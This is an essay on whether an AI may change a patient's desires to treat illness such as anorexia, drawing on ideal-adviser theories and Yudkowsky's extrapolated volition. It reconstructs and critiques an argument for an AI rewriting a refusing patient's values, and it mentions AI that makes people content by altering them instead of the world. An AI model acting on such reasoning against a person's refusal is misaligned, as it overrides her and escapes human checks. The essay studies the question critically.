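# Should an AI change what people want in order to treat mental illness? Extrapolated preferences and their limits

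## What would it mean for an AI to change what a person wants in order to treat an illness?

Treatment for mental illness often changes what the patient wants. Someone who recovers from depression starts to want company and work again, and someone who recovers from an addiction wants the drug less. AI already plays a small part in such treatment, and a more capable system might one day alter desires and drives directly. One argument would permit this even when the patient refuses, provided she would want the change after better reflection. The same argument would permit changing desires that people hold only because they are young. The main objection is that neither the patient's wishes before the change nor her wishes after it reliably show what she would rationally prefer, because the illness may have produced the first and the change itself produces the second.

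Consider an invented patient, Hanna, who is 22 and has severe anorexia nervosa. She knows that her low weight may kill her and can explain how, but she refuses to gain any. She tells her doctors that she values being thin more than a long life. Suppose an AI could safely and permanently remove her desire to be thin, and that she would then eat. She refuses this too. The danger she faces is realistic. *Nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation in adult patients*, the protocol for a pilot study in severe anorexia, states that the illness has a higher death rate than any other mental disorder and that effective treatments are lacking.

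The AI in the example would act on Hanna's motivational system, meaning the brain processes that produce her desires, aversions, drives and moods, and so guide what she does. Most desires are for things in the world, such as food, sleep or a lower weight, and philosophers call these first-order desires. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. If Hanna wished she didn't want to be thin, many people would see little to argue about, because the AI would be helping her overcome a desire she didn't want to have. In the example, however, she has no such wish and is content with wanting to be thin.

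Her earlier wishes, which she holds before anyone changes her motivation, include her refusal. The later wishes she would hold afterwards might well include gratitude. Her extrapolated preferences are what she would want if she were better informed, thought more clearly and were closer to the person she wishes to be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same idea in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his 2004 proposal for humanity as a whole.

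Doctors and courts mostly use a narrower notion, mental capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Capacity is judged separately for each decision, so Hanna might have it for signing a lease and lack it for refusing food. She understands her situation and communicates her choice, but it is harder to judge whether she can weigh the decision. If she always ranks thinness above survival, an assessor could describe thinness as a value she is weighing or as a symptom that has fixed the result beforehand, and her answers in the interview might be the same either way.

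### Relief, restored choice and a new value

"Changing what Hanna wants" could mean several things. An AI might relieve a symptom, such as the panic she feels when a meal arrives. She would still value thinness and might still refuse food, though with less distress. Or it might restore her ability to choose by loosening a preoccupation with weight that keeps her from considering anything else. She might then decide to eat or not, and a treatment that aims to restore choice has to accept either decision. Or the AI might replace the value itself, so that thinness stopped mattering to her and she stopped refusing food. In that case, whoever designed the treatment would have made the decision for her in advance.

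Clinical results are hard to sort under these headings. Surgeons have treated some patients with anorexia by deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which implanted electrodes deliver a current whose settings can alter movement, mood and desire. *Biological treatments for co-occurring eating disorders and psychological trauma*, a systematic review, describes a trial of DBS in 16 patients whose anorexia had resisted other treatment. Over 12 months, their mean body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) rose from 13.8 to 17.3, and their preoccupations and rituals around eating diminished. The trial had no blinding, so some of the improvement may have other causes. Even if DBS caused all of it, these measures can't distinguish patients who became free to eat from patients who came to care about something else.

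After nine months, one of the 16 patients asked her doctors to switch the stimulator off because recovering from being underweight caused her discomfort. If the discomfort was not only physical, she had gained weight without losing enough of her wish to be thin. Hanna might end up in the same position.

Relief could still change what a person wants, even though it seems to leave their values alone. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), the computer scientist Yampolskiy mentions an anonymous argument that wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system, might benefit some people with mental disorders and depression. The idea goes back to experiments in the 1950s by James Olds and Peter Milner, who implanted an electrode in a reward area of rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a small current. By Yampolskiy's account, the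 rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early.

Suppose stimulation of this kind ended Hanna's misery. A questionnaire about distress would classify her as well, yet she would still be starving and would have less reason than before to do anything about it. The suggestion is less strange for depression, where the inability to feel pleasure can be a large part of the illness, and doctors have tried something distantly similar. HealthDay's *Deep Brain Stimulation Yields Improvements in Refractory Depression* (2025) describes a study by Linbin Wang and colleagues in Shanghai, who treated 26 people with treatment-resistant depression by stimulating two brain regions, including the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the reward circuitry. In the phase when everyone knew the current was on, half the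 patients responded and 35 per cent went into remission. But Wang's team looked at quality of life as well as depression scores, and pleasure by itself was not the aim. A doctor who made it the aim would need to explain what the patient should still be able to want and do.

### Conversation and drugs

The ways an AI could change what a person wants differ in how much they bypass her reasoning. In conversation, the AI offers reasons, which she can reject. A drug acts on her brain chemistry whether or not she finds anything persuasive, although she usually has to keep taking it. Brain stimulation acts on a chosen circuit, sometimes within a second, and she doesn't have to do anything. Direct rewriting would set the desire itself. This ordering is rough, because a manipulative conversation can bypass reasoning more thoroughly than a pill that helps someone think clearly. Whether the ordering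 matters morally is a separate question.

AI works most independently today in conversation. The largest recent trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with a chatbot named Kai, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. On the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, students who used Kai improved by 2.17 points more than those in group therapy (95 per cent confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than those on the waiting list (1.65 to 2.65). On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, they improved by 1.99 points more than those on the waiting list (1.35 to 2.63). Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups.

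These effects are modest, and the anxiety result is weaker than it looks. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* reports that the Kai group's raw average anxiety score fell from 7.27 to 6.28, while the averages in both other groups rose. So roughly half of Kai's advantage comes from the comparison groups getting worse. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* adds that students rated their own symptoms and that about 35 per cent of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up. Shoshani also has a conflict of interest as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI anxiety matches group therapy outcomes*.

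Other trials have had mixed results. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, some of the 76 patients waiting for therapy in London received the chatbot Wysa and the others did not. Average depression scores changed by almost the same amount in both groups (2.62 and 2.59 points), but 30 of the 76 patients were lost to follow-up, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, pooled trials of therapy chatbots and found a moderate-to-large effect on depression (0.61 standard deviations) but little or none on anxiety, which is nearly the reverse of where Kai did best.

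None of this evidence covers a case like Hanna's. The Kai trial excluded students who had suicidal thoughts, took psychiatric drugs or were already in psychotherapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, did include people at high risk of eating disorders among its 210 adults. In that group, symptoms fell further in those who used the chatbot, Therabot, than in those on a waiting list, but being at high risk is far from being severely and dangerously ill. Staff also had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as talk of suicide, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from the chatbot. Everyone in these trials had agreed to take part, whereas Hanna could close the app.

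AI has a smaller role in drug treatment. It can advise the doctor who chooses a drug, but it doesn't change how the drug works. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which a language model given clinical guidelines chose suitable next treatments for bipolar depression about as often as expert clinicians did, and chose poor ones less often than community clinicians. The test was a structured exercise on a single condition. The review also reports large gaps in consistency and safety when models manage a case over several exchanges, and it recommends using them as aids rather than unsupervised decision-makers.

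### Brain stimulation that adjusts itself

Conventional DBS delivers the same current all day until a clinician changes the settings. Adaptive or "closed-loop" DBS also records brain activity through the implanted electrodes and adjusts the current in response. Its established use is in Parkinson's disease, where a rhythm called beta activity, in a small structure deep in the brain, tracks how severe the movement symptoms are. The clinician finds this rhythm in the individual patient and sets thresholds for it. The device then works more like a thermostat than what most people mean by AI, turning the current up or down as the rhythm crosses those thresholds.

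Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, date the clinical use of adaptive deep brain stimulation to January 2025. Medtronic (2025), the manufacturer, announced US approval of its system that February. Early studies are small. In one study of eight patients, well-being improved under adaptive stimulation and six chose to stay on it. Getting the settings right took an average of seven sessions. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review from April 2026, describes the long-term data as limited.

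In psychiatry the method remains experimental. The best-known result, described in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a 2026 review, comes from a single patient with depression. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the patient's amygdala that tracked the severity of the symptoms, then implanted a device that stimulated a different region whenever the pattern appeared. The depression went into rapid and lasting remission. One patient cannot show how often this would happen, and a trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health is now testing the approach. According to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, the trial's final stage compares signal-triggered stimulation with stimulation on a fixed schedule, without telling patients which they are getting. Blinding matters here. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that two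 large trials of deep brain stimulation for depression ended early because active stimulation did no better than the control condition, after smaller studies had looked encouraging.

AI in the stronger sense is used mainly to analyse recordings of brain activity. Fleeting and colleagues summarise early results from a trial in obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a machine-learning model could identify periods of severe symptoms from the electrical activity of patients' brains. The signals that indicated severe symptoms differed between participants.

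The experiment nearest to Hanna's case involved a card game. Valerie Voon's group, whose work Fleeting and colleagues also report, recorded from the brains of people with Parkinson's disease while they decided whether to bet. A rhythm called theta, measured at the moment of decision, predicted risky choices. The group then set a device to deliver one second of stimulation whenever theta rose about two standard deviations above its resting level. The nine patients who played with this stimulation became more averse to risk than they were without it, though nobody had given them a reason to bet less. The finding is limited to one kind of choice during a game, and it does not show that anyone could change a lasting value this way.

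### Direct rewriting

No existing technology can do what Hanna's case supposes. Nobody knows how to locate a value such as thinness in a brain, let alone remove it without changing the rest of the person. The nearest proposal in Fleeting and colleagues' survey would combine software that reads symptoms from brain signals with real-time steering of whole brain networks. They call it "not yet clinically feasible", and even it would target symptoms rather than values. They also report preliminary findings that stimulating sites connected to the same circuit relieved depression in patients with severe depression and caused it in patients who had none. If the effect of stimulation depends that much on the patient's state, an AI would need a very detailed model of Hanna before it could change one desire and predict what else would change.

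The AI would also need a goal, which people currently set. Therapists write the protocols behind a chatbot, doctors prescribe the drugs, and clinicians set the thresholds on an implant. Yampolskiy describes how a machine rewarded for human happiness could alter people until they were perfectly happy with the world as it is, instead of improving the world. For Hanna, the equivalent would be contentment at her present weight. To rule that out, someone has to specify what she should want instead of thinness, and her stated wishes do not answer that question.

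## How could what people would want on reflection justify such a change?

If Hanna's stated wishes can't settle what she should want, her doctors could ask what she would want if she were better placed to judge. Philosophers had turned this idea into a theory of a person's good well before Yudkowsky applied it to AI. They started from the fact that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Her wanting to marry him doesn't make it good for her. But a theory that ignored everything she cares about would be no better, since it is supposed to explain what is good for her. Loeb (1995) explains the appeal of a middle course, which bases a person's good on her own motivations, but only those she would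 have if she understood the facts.

### Brandt, Railton and Smith

The American philosopher Richard Brandt gave one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a process in which the person brings all the relevant and available facts vividly to mind and reasons about them correctly. He described this reflection as value-free, so nobody may steer it with praise or blame. He drew support from some psychotherapy methods of his day, which changed what patients did by confronting them with facts about the things they wanted.

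According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on Brandt's theory, the procedure works on associations that people formed in childhood through conditioning and then extended to similar things. Suppose Hanna lost weight during an illness at nine and received more affection than usual. She might have come to connect thinness with being loved. If she now reflected on how her family and friends actually treat her, the connection might weaken, and her desire to be thin might weaken with it.

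Brandt would distinguish knowing a fact from having it vividly in mind, so reflection might still change what Hanna wants even though she can already explain that her low weight may kill her. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 she will be very afraid of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. Reflecting vividly on that fear might extinguish her desire to start smoking without teaching her anything new.

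Brandt also meant his test to guide decisions. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask which job he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy. The professor can try to answer this without going through the therapy, by estimating where it would lead. An AI would make the same kind of estimate for Hanna, though she hasn't asked for one.

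An idealised version of a person may want things for himself that would be no use to the actual person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by treating the idealised version as an adviser. He imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to reach his ends. Railton then asks what this idealised version, A+, would want himself to want if he were about to step into A's position. A+ doesn't want more information, for instance, because he already has all of it, but he may well want A to look for some.

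Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick and, without knowing it, dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, as well as how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids and how quickly they would help. He would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Rosati (1995) named accounts like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" views and counted Brandt's among them.

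Railton's account bears closely on Hanna's case because the adviser it describes recommends desires as well as actions. If Hanna-Plus would want Hanna to stop wanting to be thin, then losing that desire is good for Hanna by Railton's definition. He adds that facts about a person, rather than the adviser's opinion, make something good for that person. The fluids are good for Lonnie because of his body, tastes and circumstances, and Lonnie-Plus merely knows those facts. The adviser's wishes therefore indicate what is good for someone, but Railton concedes in a footnote that giving a person all that knowledge could change the wishes it was meant to reveal.

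Michael Smith sets a higher standard for the adviser. According to Hills (2008), *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Smith holds in *Internal Reasons* that a person's reasons depend on what a fully rational version of her would want her actual self to do. The rational version is again an adviser, not a model to copy. A fully rational Hanna might eat an ordinary dinner calmly, but the actual Hanna would panic and might do better with a smaller one.

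Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, restates what he required of such an adviser in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. The adviser makes no factual mistakes and responds to what she vividly imagines. Her basic desires must also be suitably general and form a coherent, unified set. In Hanna's case, this last requirement supports the argument more strongly than the requirement of accurate information does. Suppose Hanna also hopes to become a nurse and to see her younger sister grow up. Her desire to be thin no matter what will defeat both hopes, so an adviser who made her desires coherent might drop it even if Hanna had every fact right. But coherence doesn't require this, because the adviser could drop the other two desires instead.

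Smith once answered this by arguing that all fully rational people would converge on the same basic desires, and few would expect them to converge on valuing thinness above survival. He now thinks his argument for convergence fails. Two excellent philosophers could each make their views as coherent as possible, reject the other's premises for reasons that satisfied them, and still disagree. Smith found no way to tell which of them had started from sound premises without assuming in advance what rational people would want. He now tries to derive conclusions about what is desirable from the nature of agency. Anyone who wants to justify treating Hanna should not rely on convergence, and should try to show what she would want on reflection, starting from her current desires.

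### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a machine that would act on what people would want on reflection. It begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Someone who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

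Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what has gone wrong. The first two concern how Fred would feel later. He would be disappointed by box A and happier with box B, and he would look back and wish he had chosen B. The other two concern what he wants already. He wanted the box with the diamond and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there, and he would have chosen B if he had known. All four are reasons to give Fred box B, so it doesn't matter which one we rely on. But they may not all be reasons to treat Hanna. She might be happier after treatment and glad of it, even though none of her present desires is for recovery.

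Another difference is that all the ways of helping Fred that Yudkowsky lists leave his desire for the diamond alone. They include advising him, letting him look inside the boxes, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and destroying box A with a flamethrower. Hanna's AI would leave her options as they are and change what she wants.

Yudkowsky's account has to do more than supply missing facts to cover such cases. He defines the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind as what people would wish if they "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", where the resulting wishes agree. "Knew more" covers Fred's ignorance about the boxes. Hanna knows the danger she is in, but she may not know what her days would be like at a healthy weight.

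"Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time or intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. Hanna might similarly work out that she can't both train as a nurse and stay at her present weight, though she plans to do both.

The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" brings in people's desires about themselves. Hanna doesn't want to stop wanting to be thin, but she may have wishes about her character. Suppose she wants to be someone who doesn't let fear control her decisions. If fear sustains her desire to be thin, that wish counts against the desire, even if she has never connected the two.

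The phrase "had grown up farther together" reflects how people change through contact with others. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate someone who makes all her decisions alone in a padded cell. In Hanna's case, the AI would have to predict her conversations with her sister and friends as well as her private thoughts.

Yudkowsky explains that, in principle, the system approximates what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, let you think for a year, and looked at your opinions after you had grown up for fifty years. It starts from a detailed model of your current mind, which limits what an AI may do in Hanna's name. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an already improved self could set the direction of improvement. You can ask what you would count as wisdom if you knew more, and then what that wiser self would count as wisdom, but each step has to begin from the last.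 An AI that first imagined Hanna recovered, and then asked that version of her whether she wanted to recover, would have skipped these steps.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later reference article, covers the version for a single person. In this version, the person knows more, has considered more arguments, understands themselves better and, to some degree, has more self-control. The article also raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds the ability to modify oneself. This matters for Hanna because, if she could edit her own desires, she would face something close to the choice the AI proposes to make for her.

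### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolation can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky offers three measures of how far to trust a result. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Spread is high when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. You might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Hanna's answer might depend on whether she first thought hard about her sister or about what it would feel like to gain weight. Railton sees a similar difficulty with his suggestion of building the fully informed adviser through a long series of small changes in belief. This gives a definite answer only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls "a big 'if'".

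Muddle, in Yudkowsky's sense, is inconsistency, as when you wouldn't want a banana if you got one but would complain indignantly if you didn't. If Hanna were muddled, she would resent the treatment if the AI gave it to her, and resent not getting it otherwise. It is at least as likely that she would show the opposite pattern, endorsing being thin for as long as she had the desire, and endorsing the loss of that desire once it was gone. This pattern doesn't fit neatly into any of Yudkowsky's definitions.

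Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard it explained. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Hanna has heard her doctors' case and rejects it, so recovery is at medium distance for her at best. Even that assumes education and argument would eventually persuade her, which would be false if she could be persuaded only by removing her desire.

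### Fred's hatred of Steve

Yudkowsky's closest example to Hanna's case is a story about murder. Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that can look inside Fred's mind sees that he hates Steve and that his talk of protecting people is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. It then extrapolates that if Fred's hatred diminished, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self.

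Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and calls this a medium-distance conclusion. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, they would treat Fred's predictable regret after losing his hatred just as they treat his regret on learning where the diamond is. The conclusion would then count as short-distance.

This comparison treats regret after a change of motivation as evidence of what Fred would want on reflection. Fred's desire for the diamond stays the same when he learns where it is, and it explains why he regrets choosing the empty box. But when his hatred fades, he loses the desire that would have driven him to murder, so the regret comes from his remaining beliefs and desires. Yudkowsky can still treat this regret as Fred's own because Fred already has a belief and a hope that oppose the hatred. If the method didn't rely on these, it would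 be easy to abuse, since an AI could just as well weaken Fred's belief that murder is wrong and predict that he would then regret having spared Steve.

The story also depends on Fred's being wrong about his own motives, as real people can be. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily justified a choice they hadn't made. One said he had chosen a woman for her smile, although the woman he had actually chosen looked solemn. The experiment concerned snap judgements about strangers, so it doesn't show that Hanna is wrong about why she values being thin, but it does mean that her sincerity doesn't prove she is right.

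### The argument and its premises

The full argument for treating Hanna, set out below, is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky's paper contains no case of anorexia, depression or any other psychiatric illness. Muehlhauser and Helm, who connect Brandt, Railton and Smith with CEV, mention two cases that are only slightly closer: Anthony, a sociopath who wishes he wanted to help people, and Ryan, who no longer desires his wife after a brain injury and wishes he did. Both men would welcome a change. Neither paper uses extrapolation to overrule a patient, though other writers may have explicitly applied it to mental illness.

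1. What a person really wants, in the sense that should guide someone trying to help her, is what she would want for her actual self if she knew more, thought more clearly and were closer to the person she wishes to be.
2. **If she would approve of a change afterwards, and would regret having gone without it, that is evidence that she really wants it, even if she refuses it now.**
3. Hanna would approve of having lost her desire to be thin and would regret having kept it. Her hopes for her work and her sister, and her wish not to live by fear, point the same way.
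4. So Hanna probably really wants to lose the desire.
5. When a person's life is at stake and gentler help has failed, a helper with strong evidence of what she really wants may act on it against her refusal.
6. Hanna's life is at stake, gentler help has failed, and the AI has strong evidence.
7. Therefore the AI may remove Hanna's desire to be thin although she refuses.

The argument is strongest when premise 3 is best supported. Suppose the AI can trace Hanna's desire to a period of loneliness at 15, and that she adopted her reasons for it later. She agrees that loneliness would be a poor reason to die. The AI can also predict, one fact at a time, how she would come to see her illness as an obstacle to the life she hopes for. Her refusal would then resemble Fred's request for box A. She would be asking for thinness because she believed it would get her something else, and deferring to her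 would not get her that thing.

Premise 2, the one in bold, is the easiest to misuse. Hanna might approve of a change afterward because she finally sees what her own hopes required, or because the AI has removed whatever would have made her object. The Arbital article on individual volition warns that taking a pill that changes what you think is right doesn't change what is right. If a pill would make you want to kill people, your future enthusiasm is no reason to take it. By the same standard, Hanna's gratitude counts only if it also follows from the way she thinks and feels now. The Fred and Steve example meets this condition because of Fred's belief and hope. If Hanna had no hopes beyond being thin, the AI would have no comparable basis for the change, only her predicted gratitude.

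A defender could drop premise 2 and rely only on a simulation of Hanna's reflection, in which she learns and thinks but keeps her present motivation. The argument would then not depend on evidence that the treatment itself produces. But her present motivation may shape how she reflects, and to correct for this, the AI would already need some idea of what healthy reflection is.

Premise 5 goes beyond the ideal-adviser theories. Railton can explain why milk is bad for Lonnie without implying that a waiter may refuse to serve it, let alone that a doctor may alter Lonnie's taste for it. Yudkowsky goes further. He gives a person's immediate decision some weight in her extrapolated volition, but adds that the extrapolation may override the decision, despite the distance, if her future self would predictably be horrified by it. He also thinks a good future might occasionally affect people in ways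 they have not consented to.

Even so, extrapolation entered this literature partly as a safeguard against changing people. Muehlhauser and Helm share Yampolskiy's worry that an AI might make people content by altering them instead of the world, and they quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned against an AI that fulfils our values "by changing our values". Defenders of Hanna's treatment can answer that her AI would pick the desires she herself would choose on reflection, whereas the AI Chalmers feared would pick whichever desires are easiest to satisfy. This answer is fair as long as the AI knows what she would choose.

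That condition is hard to meet for one patient. Yudkowsky designed CEV to extrapolate the wishes of a whole population, and he suggests that some of these may be much more predictable than any individual's. He also expects it to choose a small set of background rules for everyone and leave the details of individual lives alone. An AI confident that most people would want help if they were starving might still have little idea what Hanna would want.

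### People whose own wishes might not include rescue

Yudkowsky considers people for whom the argument would fail. He asks what would happen to infants and to people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease if an AI simply gave each person what they would want on reflection. If the AI extrapolated only from what is in their minds, it might find that they lacked the moral and social complexity to want rescue, at least as most other people understand it. A six-month-old infant has no plan to become an adult. That plan exists in human genes and in the infant's parents, so an AI that consulted only the infant might make its mind very powerful without making it an adult's.

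He finds this prospect appalling but doesn't claim to know that it is wrong. He allows that people in a distant century might tell him to let such minds go their own way. Alternatively, humanity might define a range of acceptable starting states and require every mind outside the range to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, would have to become an 18-year-old before deciding where to go from there. Childhood may not be a good model for illness, but the suggestion gives an AI a possible reason to change someone who would never ask to be changed, even on reflection.

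Yudkowsky starts with everyone's collective wishes because a system built on them can later decide to leave each person alone. If it started with separate individuals, it would have no way to revise the rules between them, so any mistake its programmers made would be permanent. He accepts that the collective version could coerce people. He proposes checks, such as a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the system off, but he offers no guarantee against coercion.

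Suppose the AI works out as carefully as possible what Hanna would want on reflection, and finds that she would still put thinness above survival. Premise 3 is then false, and her doctors can no longer say that they are giving her what she really wants. They could still argue that her mind lies outside a range of acceptable minds. But then the treatment would be justified by other people's judgement of her, and Hanna could reasonably complain if her doctors still called it her own deeper wish.

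### Where Yudkowsky would hold back

Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend, Fred, shouldn't extrapolate Fred's wishes past the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people are bad at predicting what others would want and too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good. He notes that society makes exceptions, including for parents and children, and calls these exceptions dangerous.

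A human doctor who followed this rule would leave Hanna's desire alone, since she has heard the argument and disagrees. Yudkowsky says that different precautions apply to an AI, and his two reasons suggest why. A capable AI might predict Hanna's reflection far better than her friends could, and it needn't share the human taste for meddling. But someone has to verify both. His safety rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do, so Hanna's doctors would first need to see the AI predict what patients want on reflection more accurately than the doctors can.

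Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should give considerable weight to a warning from a person's distant future self, but that an instruction to do something specific should lose force quickly as the distance and the uncertainty grow. He imagines an 80 per cent probability that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. This may not be a good reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake today, but it probably is a reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the uncertainty becomes too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

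In Hanna's case, the asymmetry supports keeping her alive more strongly than it supports changing her. If she would one day be horrified to have starved, that is a warning, and preventing her death leaves many possible futures open. Giving her a particular new attitude to her body narrows those futures much more, which by Yudkowsky's standard requires a more predictable and less muddled wish. Her future self might also warn against removing her desire. An AI that predicted she would be horrified by both the starvation and the rewriting would have a reason to look for another option, such as feeding her without changing her values, although she refuses that too.

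Before he had finished the paper, Yudkowsky came to regard these rules about influence as guesses about what would make a future pleasant to live in, and decided that they didn't belong in the AI's starting design. His reasons were that such rules add complexity and possible error, and that building them in from the start might make it too hard for humanity to agree on a better system. He allowed that they might still appear in the starting design if they didn't get in the way. So CEV doesn't guarantee the asymmetry as a protection. But Yudkowsky's reasons concern a machine that would set the terms of humanity's whole future, and a hospital that used an AI to treat Hanna could adopt the rule on the first day and revise it later.

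## Can reflection be simulated without first deciding what counts as healthy?

To predict what Hanna would want on reflection, an AI has to start from some version of her. It could copy her mind as it is, add whatever facts she lacks, and give the copy years to think. The copy would keep her fear of food and her attachment to thinness, and might use those years to find better arguments for starving. Or the AI could remove the illness before the copy starts thinking. A healthy copy would almost certainly want to eat, but only because the AI had already decided that her wish to be thin should be removed.

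Defenders of extrapolation could escape this dilemma by showing that the illness would disappear after enough honest reflection. If they can't show this, they would need a way to identify the illness that doesn't depend on disapproving of what the patient wants.

### Starting from the ill mind

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to say which patients are deciding for themselves. Freyenhagen and O'Shea, in *Hidden Substance*, call an account of autonomy normatively neutral if it holds a person only to values and norms that she accepts or would accept. The law on mental capacity has a similar aim. The English test examines how a patient decides, not what she decides, so that doctors can't overrule her merely for having unusual values (Craigie 2013, *Capacity, value neutrality and the ability to consider the future*). An AI that extrapolated only from Hanna's own mind would also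 be neutral in this sense, and would probably share any flaws that neutral tests have.

Freyenhagen and O'Shea try such tests on an invented patient, Lucy, whose anorexia has brought her close to organ failure. Lucy is usually lucid, but she still feels too fat, doubts she is as ill as her doctors say, and minds gaining weight more than dying. One test is whether her desires and beliefs plainly contradict each other. They don't, because she ranks everything else below thinness. Another is whether her decision expresses an enduring identity. It does, and if someone removed her anorexia with a magic wand, she would deny that the person who remained was her.

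Another test is whether Lucy would disown her desire if she knew its history. She might discover in therapy that her drive to be thin began as a reaction to overbearing parents, and conclude that she has all the more reason to keep control of her body, the one thing they can't easily take from her. Brandt expected a desire to weaken once a person vividly understood the accident that had produced it, but Lucy would understand the accident and keep her desire. This possibility does the most to weaken the case for treating Hanna, which looked strongest if Hanna agreed that loneliness was a poor reason to die.

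Freyenhagen and O'Shea conclude that neutral tests count some people as autonomous who are not. They acknowledge that they rely mainly on intuition about such cases. A defender of neutrality can reply that Lucy is autonomous and has terrible values. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the AI to treat her.

Some real patients resemble Lucy. For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), Tan, Hope and colleagues interviewed ten girls and young women with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that assesses whether a patient understands information about her treatment, sees that it applies to her, reasons with it and can express a choice. According to *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, the researchers already suspected from their clinical work that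 the MacCAT-T might not suit these patients. In the open interviews, they found a different kind of difficulty, in how patients processed their thoughts and what they valued. One participant, quoted by Freyenhagen and O'Shea, said, "I wasn't really bothered about dying, as long as I died thin," and insisted that anorexia was part of her identity.

Ten interviews can't show how common this is. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* describes a larger study by Elzakkers and colleagues, in which clinicians judged that 46 of 70 women with anorexia had full mental capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The MacCAT-T gave nearly the same totals, 43 and 25. Perhaps most patients with anorexia can decide about treatment, or perhaps the clinicians overlooked what the MacCAT-T doesn't measure.

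*Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, another response to Tan's study, concludes that the MacCAT-T may not be a valid measure of competence in some cases of anorexia. But anyone who says that a test has missed a patient's incapacity needs another way of detecting it. Here that seems to be a conviction that no competent person would value thinness above life. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the complaint that assessors reason in a circle, presuming incapacity from the anorexia itself.

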